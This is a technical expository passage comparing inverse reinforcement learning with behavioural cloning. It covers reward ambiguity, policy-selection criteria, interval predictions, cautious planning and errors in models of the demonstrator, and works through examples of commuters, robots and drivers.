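These findings only partly apply to demonstrations. A preference includes a rejected response, which is direct evidence of what to avoid. Demonstrations show only what the demonstrator chose, and a reward learner usually has to produce the bad examples itself by practising. Neither study tests whether a reward still works under new dynamics, because the rules for adding tokens never change.

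The link between log-probabilities and copying still holds in SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that a simple version of SPIN changes the model, on average, exactly as supervised copying does, because the term for the model's own attempts averages to zero. Contrasting demonstrations with the model's own behaviour therefore gives no advantage over cloning in this case, since the reward is only the policy in another form.

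*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* still repeats the general claim. This 2026 overview argues that modelling the demonstrator's reward generalises better than copying and cites the quadratic bound on a clone's errors. Other work from 2026 compares copying with training on a reward, but the rewards don't come from the demonstrations alone:

- In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a model trained on scores from a 20-billion-parameter language model beat one that copied the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model on every benchmark. The copying model also got worse at mathematics. Here the reward brought in a second model's judgement.
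- *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an automatic check of correctness with a scoring function that learns to tell human demonstrations from the model's output. In repairing software, copying gave short, human-like changes that often didn't work, while training on correctness alone ignored the human style. The demonstrations supply only the part of the reward that concerns style.
- *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the learner a reward for correct answers. On the hard tasks, one pass through demonstrated answers raised a small model's score from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of training on the reward left it at 0.314. The paper acknowledges that 15 steps is very few.

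The last result shows that the simplicity argument leaves out the work of finding a policy. Even when the reward is short, correct and easy to learn, the learner still has to search for behaviour that earns it. That search may be slow, though demonstrations can save most of it.

### Behaviour the learner can't reproduce

The simplicity argument is about scarce data, but another argument for inferring rewards applies with any amount of data, provided the learner is less capable than the demonstrator. Suppose a demonstrator crosses a stream by a footbridge half the time and jumps across the other half. A robot can walk over the bridge but can't work out how to jump. A clone tries to match both habits, so it attempts a jump half the time and falls in. A reward learner can infer that the bridge is acceptable, because the demonstrator would otherwise use it less, and can then take the bridge every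 time.

The difference comes from the training objectives. Cloning with the usual logarithmic loss heavily penalises a policy that gives a low probability to anything the demonstrator did, so the clone keeps trying to jump even though its attempts go wrong. Training on a reward scores the learner's own behaviour, so the robot can drop one of the demonstrator's habits without penalty.

Under soft optimality, the demonstrator's choice frequencies also show how much value the robot gives up by taking the bridge instead of jumping. If the demonstrator used the bridge only 5% of the time, jumping would be better than the bridge by about 2.9λ, but the bridge might still be better for the robot than falling in.

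This argument works only if the reward extends correctly to failures the demonstrator never had. A reward for reaching the far bank does, because a robot in the stream gets no reward. The log π reward may not, since it rates a take-off as highly as a step onto the bridge and the recordings don't show what to do in the water. The robot also has to discover that its jumps fail, by practising or from an accurate model of its own body. An engineer who already knows this could delete the jumps from the recordings, and an ordinary clone would then take the bridge every time.

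## Choosing a policy while many rewards remain possible

Restricting the reward and preferring simple rewards both narrow the choice, but either can select the wrong reward. If the learner cannot trust any such assumption or collect more data, it still has to act in the new environment, even though the optimal actions there differ between feasible rewards.

### Three criteria

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three ways of choosing. All of them use the loss in value,

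L(π, r) = max V^π*(r) − V^π(r),

where V^π(r) is the value of policy π in the new environment under reward r, and the maximum is over all policies π*. If F is the set of feasible rewards, the learner can choose the policy π that minimises one of the following:

- **Loss under any one feasible reward:** min L(π, r) over r in F.
- **Worst loss:** max L(π, r) over r in F and in some bounded set B.
- **Average loss:** ∫ w(r) L(π, r) dr over F, where w(r) is the weight given to reward r.

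The learner can satisfy the first criterion by picking any feasible reward and planning with it, since the resulting policy has no loss under that reward. Many standard algorithms do this. But the chosen reward may be far from the true one. For the commuter, the learner could equally well pick "dislikes jams" or "dislikes fast traffic". During the roadworks, a planner that always takes the better route would use the ring road if the learner had picked "dislikes jams" and the bridge if it had picked "dislikes fast traffic".

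The other two criteria use all the feasible rewards, but their results depend on how those rewards are bounded or weighted. Suppose the ring road is worth −25 to the commuter, a clear bridge −10 + k and a jammed bridge −40 − 4k. Every k fits her behaviour before the roadworks. During them, the ring road is better than the bridge by 2.7 + 1.8k, which can be any number, positive or negative. Without a bound on the rewards, both routes therefore have an infinite worst loss. The table shows the results for two different bounds, with every permitted k given equal weight in the average.

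| Permitted rewards | Permitted k | Worst loss on the bridge | Worst loss on the ring road | Route with the smaller worst loss | Route with the smaller average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 0 | −10 to 2.5 | 7.2 | 15.3 | Bridge | Bridge |
| −100 to 0 | −10 to 10 | 20.7 | 15.3 | Ring road | Ring road |

Widening the bound reverses both recommendations, although it adds no information about the commuter. Randomising can reduce the learner's worst-case loss further. With the narrower bound, taking the bridge 68% of the time limits this loss to 4.9, but that percentage also depends on the bound.

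Lazzati and Metelli proposed the worst-loss criterion in earlier work. They now object that it can be too conservative, that nobody knows what bias a particular bound introduces, and that the policy is generally hard to compute. They prefer the average, but choosing the weights remains a problem.

### Equal weights are not neutral

A uniform prior gives every reward within fixed limits the same weight, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that it favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir suggested this prior for Bayesian reward inference.

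The proof uses a small example that we can describe with two cafés. A very patient customer can keep going to a café that serves one drink or move for good to a café that serves two. Her enjoyment of each drink is an independent random number between −1 and 1. She should stay only if the single drink is better than both of the others, which happens a third of the time. If we weight all rewards equally, moving is therefore twice as likely as staying to be the better choice, because either of the second café's drinks could be her favourite.

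The same problem occurs under soft optimality. Suppose there is one state with two actions, λ = 1, and both rewards lie between −1 and 1. The rewards can differ by at most 2, so the demonstrator can't take either action more than 88% of the time. The prior therefore gives no weight to a demonstrator who takes one action 90% of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli replace the limits on rewards with limits on long-run values and advantages. Under soft optimality, each feasible reward is λ log π(a|s) plus the shaping term for some V. If every V(s) may lie between −C and C, the set of possible V is the same for every policy. Changing the policy then shifts the set of rewards without changing its size, so every policy gets the same total weight, provided the advantages of its rarest actions stay within their limit. The same idea works for exact optimality, with an extra scaling factor that depends on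 the policy.

However, weighting policies evenly doesn't by itself improve the final choice. Once the learner knows the demonstrator's policy in every state, only the relative weights of the rewards that fit this policy matter. If we divide each reward's weight under the uniform prior by the total weight of all rewards that produce the same policy, every policy that had any weight gets the same total, but the average-loss recommendation doesn't change. A prior that weights policies evenly can therefore change the recommendation only if it distributes weight differently among the rewards that fit the same policy. Lazzati and Metelli also show that a prior that weights policies evenly in the original environment can weight them unevenly in a new one.

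They don't claim that demonstrators' rewards really follow their prior. They offer it as a mathematical device for choosing a policy without further information.

### Planning with the average reward

Once we have chosen the weights, the average criterion is easy to apply. Write d_π(s,a) for the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is then a weighted sum of rewards,

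V^π(r) = Σ d_π(s,a) r(s,a).

If the weights w add up to 1, the average loss of π is

∫ w(r) max V^π*(r) dr − Σ d_π(s,a) r̄(s,a),

where r̄ is the average of the feasible rewards. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is the value of π under r̄. Minimising the average loss is therefore the same as planning with the average reward. Ramachandran and Amir used essentially the same argument.

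The commuter example can be used to check this. With permitted rewards from −50 to 0, the average k is −3.75, so a clear bridge is worth −13.75 on average and a jammed one −25. During the roadworks the bridge is worth −20.5 on average, which is better than −25. With the wider bound, the average k is 0 and the ring road is the better choice.

Lazzati and Metelli find simple formulas for the average reward under their own prior. Two of these appeared earlier as rewards that reproduce cloning.

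| Behaviour model | Average reward, up to scale |
|---|---|
| Exact optimality | 1 for the demonstrator's action, 0 for other actions, and 1 divided by the number of actions in states the demonstrator never visits |
| Soft optimality, every state visited | log π(a\|s) |
| Exponential choice without a bonus for randomising, every state visited | log π(a\|s) minus the log probability of the likeliest action |

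To be exactly optimal, the learner only has to see at least one example of each state that the demonstrator visits. If there are 50 such states and each appears in at least 5% of recordings, about 140 recordings are enough to calculate the average reward exactly with 95% confidence.

### Whether the average policy is a clone

Under the third formula, the most likely action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a lower reward. A planner that always takes the most likely action therefore gets the highest possible total, whatever the new dynamics are. The same is true under exact optimality if the demonstrator visits every state. In both cases, the average criterion selects the cloned policy with its random variation removed. The commuter would take the bridge every morning during the roadworks, even if she hates jams.

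Under soft optimality, the answer depends on whether the learner's score includes the bonus for randomising. If it does, the same proof works because the bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so the planner reproduces the cloned policy exactly.

If the score leaves out the bonus, the planner can depart from the clone just because the demonstrator was more predictable in one place than another. Suppose the demonstrator turned left at the junction 60% of the time instead of 80%, and the roads then swap destinations. The planner always turns right, because the total for turning right is log 0.4 + 0.9 log 0.9 = −1.01, while the total for turning left is log 0.6 + 0.9 log 0.5 = −1.13. Turning right now leads to x, where the demonstrator was more predictable than at y, but the demonstrations contain no evidence that the demonstrator liked x better.

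The two methods also differ in states the demonstrator never visited. Lazzati and Metelli simulated a grid of 100 squares where the agent could move in four directions or stand still. In the new environment, every move went in the opposite direction. They compared their policy with one that matched the demonstrator's visits and actions as closely as the new dynamics allowed. The policies were similar, and both tried to repeat the demonstrated actions. The main difference was that matching gave more weight to squares where the demonstrator had spent more time.

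One of their demonstrators walks right for a few squares and then stops. Suppose the walk takes four steps and starts away from the edge of the grid. With γ = 0.95, the average reward leads the planner to press "left" four times, which now moves it right, and then stand still where the demonstrator stood. This is worth 16.3, because standing still there earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.7, the planner presses "right", which moves it left off the path, then comes back and starts again. Repeating this loop is worth 2.2, while walking to the stopping place and staying there is worth 0.8.

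The patient planner reaches the demonstrator's destination, whereas a clone that keeps pressing "right" would not. But the planner goes to that destination because it can repeat a recorded action there indefinitely. The same kind of steering back to familiar behaviour worked for some rewards in the two-state world and failed for others.

### Reporting an interval

Economists often need to predict behaviour rather than act, so they don't have to settle on one reward. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) showed that a prediction can be determined even when the reward is not. For predictions that aren't determined, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) propose reporting the whole range of possible predictions in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*.

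The researcher chooses a quantity to predict, such as how often a firm will be active after a change in conditions, and places some mild restrictions on the reward. A computer then searches for the largest and smallest values of that quantity over all rewards that fit the recorded behaviour and meet the restrictions, assuming people respond optimally to the change. If the quantity is a single number that varies continuously and the restrictions keep the rewards bounded, every value between these two is also possible.

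For example, suppose the commuter's rewards lie between −50 and 0 and λ is 5. She could then take the bridge on anywhere from 19% to 96% of mornings during the roadworks. If we also assume that she doesn't prefer a jammed bridge to a clear one, the range narrows to 19% to 83%. This assumption is weak, but it implies that the roadworks can't make her use the bridge more often, so the cloned policy's prediction of 83% is now the top of the range.

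Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated firm that enters and leaves a market. A subsidy cuts its entry cost by 20%. They add three sets of restrictions one after another:

1. Staying out of the market earns nothing, entry and fixed costs aren't negative, and the researcher knows how demand affects profits before those costs.
2. An active firm earns at least as much when demand is high. Entering costs at least one period's profit, but no more than the firm could expect to earn by staying forever.
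3. The scrap value of the firm's equipment doesn't depend on demand.

| Long-run effect of the subsidy | True effect | First set | First two sets | All three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being active, percentage points | −6.38 | −12.35 to 0 | −12.35 to −3.41 | −12.35 to −4.21 |
| Consumer surplus | −0.09 | −0.17 to 0 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.17 to −0.06 |
| Value of the firm | 0.95 | 0 to 1.82 | 0.45 to 1.82 | 0.64 to 1.82 |

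The first two sets are enough to show that the subsidy makes the firm active less often. This is surprising, but a firm loses less by leaving if it can return cheaply later. The same two sets rule out the common assumption that the scrap value is zero. A researcher who assumed this would have got a single precise prediction from a reward that conflicts with milder beliefs about the market.

Intervals can also show which assumption supports a policy recommendation. Kalouptsidi and colleagues revisit a 2007 study by Das, Roberts and Tybout, using data on 64 Colombian fabric producers. With all three sets of restrictions, a subsidy on export revenue brings in about 15.1 pesos of exports per peso spent, a subsidy on fixed costs 11.9 to 12.6, and one on entry costs 8.9 to 9.4. This confirms the ranking in the original study. Without the third set, the range for the fixed-cost subsidy widens to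 11.7–13.3 and the range for the entry-cost subsidy to 7.9–12.9. These ranges overlap, so we can no longer tell which of the two subsidies is better.

However, overlapping ranges don't prove that the ranking can reverse. The highest figure for entry subsidies and the lowest for fixed-cost subsidies may come from different rewards, and then there may be no single reward that puts entry subsidies ahead. A range for the difference between the two subsidies would settle this. Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Even with all three sets, the 90% confidence interval for the entry subsidy runs from 5.0 to 13.6.

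### Avoiding what the data do not cover

An agent can use the same uncertainty to act cautiously. Bayesian reward inference assigns a probability to each possible reward by starting with a prior and giving more weight to rewards that make the demonstrations likely. Planning with the average of these rewards isn't cautious, because a place that might be very good or very bad can have the same average as one that is certainly mediocre.

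Suppose a robot can take ten ordinary steps round an obstacle or a four-step short cut. Each ordinary step has a reward of −1, but two steps of the short cut cross a surface that never appeared in the robot's data. The reward for each of those two steps could be anything from −10 to 10, with an average of 0.

| Route | Lowest value | Average value | Highest value | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
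| Round the obstacle | −10 | −10 | −10 | 28 |
| Short cut | −22 | −2 | 18 | 12 |

A robot that maximises its average value takes the short cut. So does one that minimises its worst loss, because a missed opportunity counts as a loss. Only a robot that maximises its lowest possible value goes round. A "worst-case" method therefore avoids unfamiliar things only if it maximises the worst value rather than minimising the worst loss.

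Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used cautious planning in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent receives a designer's reward function instead of demonstrations, and treats it as evidence about what she wants. The method assumes that she was more likely to choose a reward function if it led to behaviour that served her true aims in the training environments she had in mind. If those environments lacked some type of terrain, her choice gives no information about it, so the agent remains as uncertain about that terrain as it was under the prior.

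In one example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target along dirt paths and doesn't think of lava, which is absent from the training maps. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive across lava on a new map. A cautious robot considers a sample of possible true rewards, some of which make lava very bad, and goes around it.

Comparing the lowest values requires a common zero point. Adding a constant to a reward often leaves it fitting the data equally well, so whichever reward happened to have the lowest constant would always look worst. The planner therefore has to measure each reward relative to something fixed, such as the starting state, and the choice of reference determines what counts as safe.

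Caution also makes the robot avoid harmless things that are unfamiliar, such as a new carpet, just as it avoids lava. If every route crosses something unfamiliar, caution may do little to help it choose one. The robot also needs features that distinguish lava from dirt. If its sensors record both as "brown ground", the data appear to cover both, and the robot has no reason to go round the lava.

### What several clones can and cannot detect

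A defender of reward inference could argue that knowing which rewards remain possible is an advantage in itself. Even if the learner can't tell how the demonstrator would act, it can recognise this and ask or act cautiously. A single cloned policy gives no such warning, because its probabilities describe how much the demonstrator's choices varied rather than how reliable the policy's predictions are.

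But an engineer can train several clones instead of one, using different samples of the demonstrations or different random starting points. The clones tend to agree in states with plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (2020), Kianté Brantley, Wen Sun and Mikael Henaff train a learner to copy the demonstrator and to avoid situations where the clones disagree. In a related method, EnsembleDAgger, the demonstrator takes over when the clones disagree too much.

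Lazzati and Metelli point out that their average reward for exact optimality resembles these methods because it also depends on which states the demonstrator visited. If a robot drifts off a path, disagreement among several clones can therefore warn of the drift much as a set of feasible rewards can. With practice or a model of the dynamics, the robot can also use the clones' disagreement to return to the path.

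Roadworks, by contrast, triple the chance of a jam but leave the commuter starting from home, where each clone has about 200 recorded mornings to learn from. The clones all predict that she will take the bridge on roughly 83% of mornings, both before and after the roadworks, because nothing in their input has changed. The feasible rewards, combined with the new dynamics, give predictions from 19% to 96%, which warns of an uncertainty that the clones' predictions don't show.

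An engineer could add an alarm that goes off whenever the dynamics change. It would detect the roadworks, but it would also go off for a change that affects every action equally and leaves behaviour the same. The 2021 test by Kalouptsidi and colleagues can separate the two cases without estimating a reward. The engineer could use it to tell when a clone is unreliable, although the test relies on the same model of purposeful behaviour as reward inference. The engineer would still have to calculate the range over feasible rewards to find out how wrong the prediction could be.

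Only methods that keep track of the whole range of possible rewards have this advantage, and most reward-inference algorithms return a single reward. Training several reward networks may not help, because they may all be biased toward the same kind of reward and so agree with each other. Strongly restricting which rewards are considered has the same effect. In the example of the cyclist who avoids a steep ramp, all the state-only rewards that fit the cyclist's turns lead to the same wrong prediction about the swapped roads, so a learner restricted to them sees no disagreement that would reveal the error.

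## When the assumed model of the demonstrator is wrong

Reward inference needs a theory of why the demonstrator acts as it does, whereas cloning doesn't. The calculations so far have assumed a demonstrator that looks ahead with a known discount factor, knows where each action leads, takes better actions more often and sees nothing that the learner can't see. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner can infer the wrong reward even from perfect recordings, and its predictions can be wrong even when every feasible reward agrees on them.

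### A short-sighted demonstrator

With γ = 0.9, every feasible reward at the junction implied that removing action m would cut the probability of turning left from 80% to 33%. Suppose the demonstrator instead has γ = 0, so it cares only about the reward for the turn itself. Losing m at the next stop doesn't affect its choice, and it still turns left 80% of the time. The clone predicts this correctly, while a learner that assumes γ = 0.9 is wrong by 47 percentage points, whichever feasible reward it picks.

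The learner couldn't have detected a wrong discount factor from the original recordings, because some reward fits them whatever discount factor it assumes. As *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out, the inferred reward is still well defined when the behaviour model is false, but it need not be the demonstrator's own. If all the feasible rewards lead to the same prediction, that shows only that the prediction follows from the model.

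After the removal, the odds of turning left are 4 × 0.1^γ to 1. If the learner sees how often the demonstrator turns left when m is unavailable, it can solve for γ. But it would mistake a patient demonstrator that doesn't know about the removal for a short-sighted one, since both turn left 80% of the time.

How far ahead people plan may depend on the situation. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Standard AIRL assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future. The new version trains several policies on one shared reward, each trained with direct credit for rewards over a different stretch of time, such as 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for the drivers. Another network mixes these policies according to the situation.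 On held-out episodes, the share of actions predicted correctly rose from 55% to 65% for pedestrians and from 63% to 72% for drivers.

The shared reward was consistent with the one that standard AIRL learned, so the gain seems to come from a better model of how people plan. However, the researchers fitted the mixing network directly to the recorded actions, as in behavioural cloning, which may explain part of the gain. The held-out episodes also came from the same two tasks, so they don't test whether the reward transfers to new dynamics.

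### Harmless errors and harmful ones

Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the behaviour model a learner can tolerate. In their strictest test, the learner has unlimited data from a demonstrator that departs from the model, and must still infer a reward that correctly ranks all policies in the original environment.

For the soft-optimal model, only a wrong noise level passes this test. If the learner assumes λ = 10 instead of 5 for the commuter who cares only about minutes lost, it infers from her 83% a gap in value of 16.2 instead of 8.1, and doubles every reward. A planner that also uses λ = 10 still predicts that she will take the bridge on 37% of mornings during roadworks, because the two errors cancel. Villin and colleagues use this to extend their transfer guarantee to demonstrators whose noise level differs from the one assumed, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the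 limit on its size. The error matters if the planner combines the inferred reward with an amount from elsewhere. If it subtracts a toll of 5 from the value of the bridge without rescaling the toll, it predicts that she will take the bridge on 75% of mornings instead of 65%.

A learner that only needs the best policy in the original environment can sometimes tolerate more error in its model of the demonstrator. If it assumes the exponential rule without a bonus for randomising, the demonstrator's mistakes can follow almost any pattern, provided that in every state the demonstrator takes each action sometimes and the best ones most often. But a learner that assumes the demonstrator is exactly optimal can tolerate no error under Skalse and Abate's definitions, which also require the model to leave little ambiguity when it is correct.

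Errors in the discount factor γ and the dynamics are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that with any error in γ or the dynamics, however small, the learner can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 from the true reward.

A small error can do this at the junction. Suppose x is worth 1,000 more than y, but the demonstrator dislikes the left turn by 898.6. With γ = 0.9, the discounted gain and the dislike almost cancel, leaving the usual advantage of 1.39 and 80% left turns. A learner that knows what x and y are worth but assumes γ = 0.89 concludes that the demonstrator dislikes the turn by only 888.6. A demonstrator with that reward and the true γ would turn left practically every time.

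This example depends on enormous rewards that nearly cancel, and the theorem also describes the worst case. Without m, assuming γ = 0.89 instead of 0.9 changes the prediction by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed policy, but note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely.

In practice, the errors may not be small. Skalse and Abate say that reinforcement learning researchers typically choose γ somewhat arbitrarily. They also cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, which no single γ can describe because the first delay reduces a reward's value by a larger proportion than later delays of the same length.

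The learner needs to know what the demonstrator believes about the dynamics as well as what the dynamics are. If the commuter thinks the bridge jams 40% of the time, when the true figure is 20%, she takes it on only 63% of mornings. A learner that assumes she knows the true figure infers that she cares a third as much about lost time as she does. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies a wider ambiguity, in which behaviour leaves open both an agent's reward and its whole model of the world.

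### Telling wants from mistakes

A learner might try to infer the behaviour model along with the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that behaviour alone can't separate the two. It models a person as a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. For every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces the same policy.

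Every reward therefore fits the demonstrator's behaviour, including rewards that differ from the true one by much more than potential shaping. A second environment could resolve the ambiguity at the junction, but it may not resolve this one. Without assumptions about the planner, a robot also can't do much to limit its worst-case loss. Whatever policy it follows, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

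Most of these planners look contrived, so a preference for simple explanations might seem to rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

- The person always follows the recorded policy, whatever the reward, and her reward is zero.
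- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and gets 1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and gets −1 for the recorded action and 0 for any other.

An explanation consists of a planner and a reward that together produce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the policy. The absurd explanations need only the policy and a few extra lines of code. A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it also identifies which of the demonstrator's actions were mistakes.

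A learner that looks for the simplest combination of planner and reward can end up copying the demonstrator, because it may choose a reward of 1 for the recorded action, and maximising that reward results in cloning.

Preferring simple explanations also fails to rule out the reverse of the true reward. Suppose the sensible explanation is changed by reversing the sign of the reward and adding a line to the planner that reverses it back. The program is barely longer, but it now describes a demonstrator who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. The two explanations predict the same behaviour in every environment, and the forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to two theories in physics that always agree, either of which will do for making predictions. But a robot that competently pursued the reversed reward would work against the demonstrator. This matters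 because, as Armstrong and Mindermann note, people often prefer to learn a reward precisely when the robot has to outperform humans.

The simplicity argument is only partly formal. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, and one can invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that reasonable languages aren't like this, but what makes a language reasonable is still an open question.

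### Assumptions that may be good enough

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that reward inference can work well on many well-specified problems. They conclude that it needs assumptions that observation can't supply, and that people already share many of these. When a friend blunders in a chess game, we don't think she wanted to lose, and other people usually agree. For a limited task, a few such assumptions may be enough. An engineer building a driving system can safely rule out the possibility that drivers want to crash but keep failing, without a complete theory of human psychology.

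Skalse and Abate suggest combining demonstrations with other kinds of data. For example, a driver could explain why she slowed down or say which of two routes she prefers. Her answers are also behaviour, so interpreting them still requires an assumption about how they relate to what she wants. But it may be safer to assume that she answers simple questions honestly than that she plans every journey well.

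More realistic behaviour models can help too. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and more accurate models led to smaller ones. They also report that Shah and colleagues had significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the behaviour model from data in 2019. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier models of human error assume the person's policy stays fixed, whereas a real demonstrator may still be learning the task.

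*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) shows how a learner can mistake a demonstrator's limited attention for a preference. In its driving task, a driver who is watching the traffic cones may not notice a patch of ice and may drive over it. The comparison model assumes that drivers notice everything, so it has to explain this behaviour in other ways, including a bonus for driving over ice. A robot that noticed every patch and planned with that bonus might steer towards the ice.

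### Several imperfect demonstrators

A learner can assume a limit on how much value people's mistakes lose, instead of modelling how they go wrong. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set such a limit, ε, for each demonstrator. A reward is feasible if every demonstrator's loss in value under it is within her own limit.

Two commuters have the same tastes. One always takes the bridge and loses at most five minutes by doing so, which means the ring road is at most five minutes better. The other always takes the ring road and loses at most two minutes, so the bridge is at most two minutes better. These limits hold whether the commuters choose badly out of habit or short-sightedness.

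Each new demonstrator can shrink the set of feasible rewards but never enlarge it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues compare this set with the rewards that would fit an ideal demonstrator, even though the learner never sees one. Under any reward in the set, the ideal policy's loss is at most

‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

where d* is how often the ideal policy takes each action in each state, d is the same for any mixture of the real demonstrators, and ε is the average limit for that mixture. (The frequencies give less weight to later steps, and the rewards add up to 1.) The bound is therefore small if some mixture comes close to ideal behaviour and has a small average limit. Even if none does, a varied group can be enough, provided that their limits exclude every reward under which the ideal policy would do badly.

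Maximum-entropy inference can do worse, even with a separate noise level for each demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases where its error stays above a fixed size however small their own bound becomes. This happens because the method tends to give high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their common mistakes.

The new guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If the first commuter really loses eight minutes, a limit of five minutes excludes the true reward, and more recordings of her won't change that. Someone has to know these limits without knowing the reward. Test scores might provide them for trainee pilots, but it's harder to see what would for commuters. A constant reward also remains feasible, so the learner still has to choose among many rewards.

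### What the recordings leave out

The demonstrator may also have seen something that the recordings don't show. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes drone footage of a driver following another car, which brakes half the time. The driver watches the front car's tail light, which the drone doesn't record, and always keeps a good distance by accelerating only when that car isn't braking.

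In the footage, she accelerates half the time for no visible reason. A clone therefore accelerates at random and keeps a good distance only half the time. A reward learner does no better, even if it already knows that she wants a good distance. Her distance in the footage was always good, whether she accelerated or held back, so both actions look perfect. If the learner accelerates every time, it also keeps a good distance only half the time.

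Hidden information therefore harms both cloning and reward inference. In this example, no policy that ignores the light can score better than half. The reward learner also wrongly predicts a perfect score. If it had to infer her reward by assuming soft optimality, it would also infer from the even split that she was indifferent, although she knew what to do each time.

Cloning and reward inference also need similar conditions to succeed. Bareinboim and colleagues use a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others, to work out what the learner needs to observe. Cloning matches the demonstrator's performance if the observed variables account for every link between her actions and the outcome other than the effect of the actions themselves. It can also succeed if later actions make up for a mistake in an earlier one. Reward inference works under the same conditions once the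 learner has dropped any variables it doesn't need. Taking an extra variable into account can make a clone do worse, as it did in one simulated diagram.

When the learner has access to everything relevant, some information about the reward can give reward inference an advantage. In a version of the example without the tail light, accelerating always leads to a good distance, and the driver accelerates 90% of the time. The clone also accelerates 90% of the time, while a learner given the information that she wants a good distance accelerates every time and does better than she does.

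Bareinboim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation with hidden variables, where the learner knew the reward rose with two of the features. With the causal diagram, reward inference beat the demonstrator and cloning matched it. The standard versions of both methods did worse than the demonstrator.

The two approaches can also differ if the information is missing from the recordings but available to the learner later. Suppose the learner's car has a camera that detects tail lights. The clone can't use the camera, because the recordings don't link tail lights to the driver's actions, but a planner can use it if it has the aim of keeping a good distance and has learned from other data how cars move when they brake.
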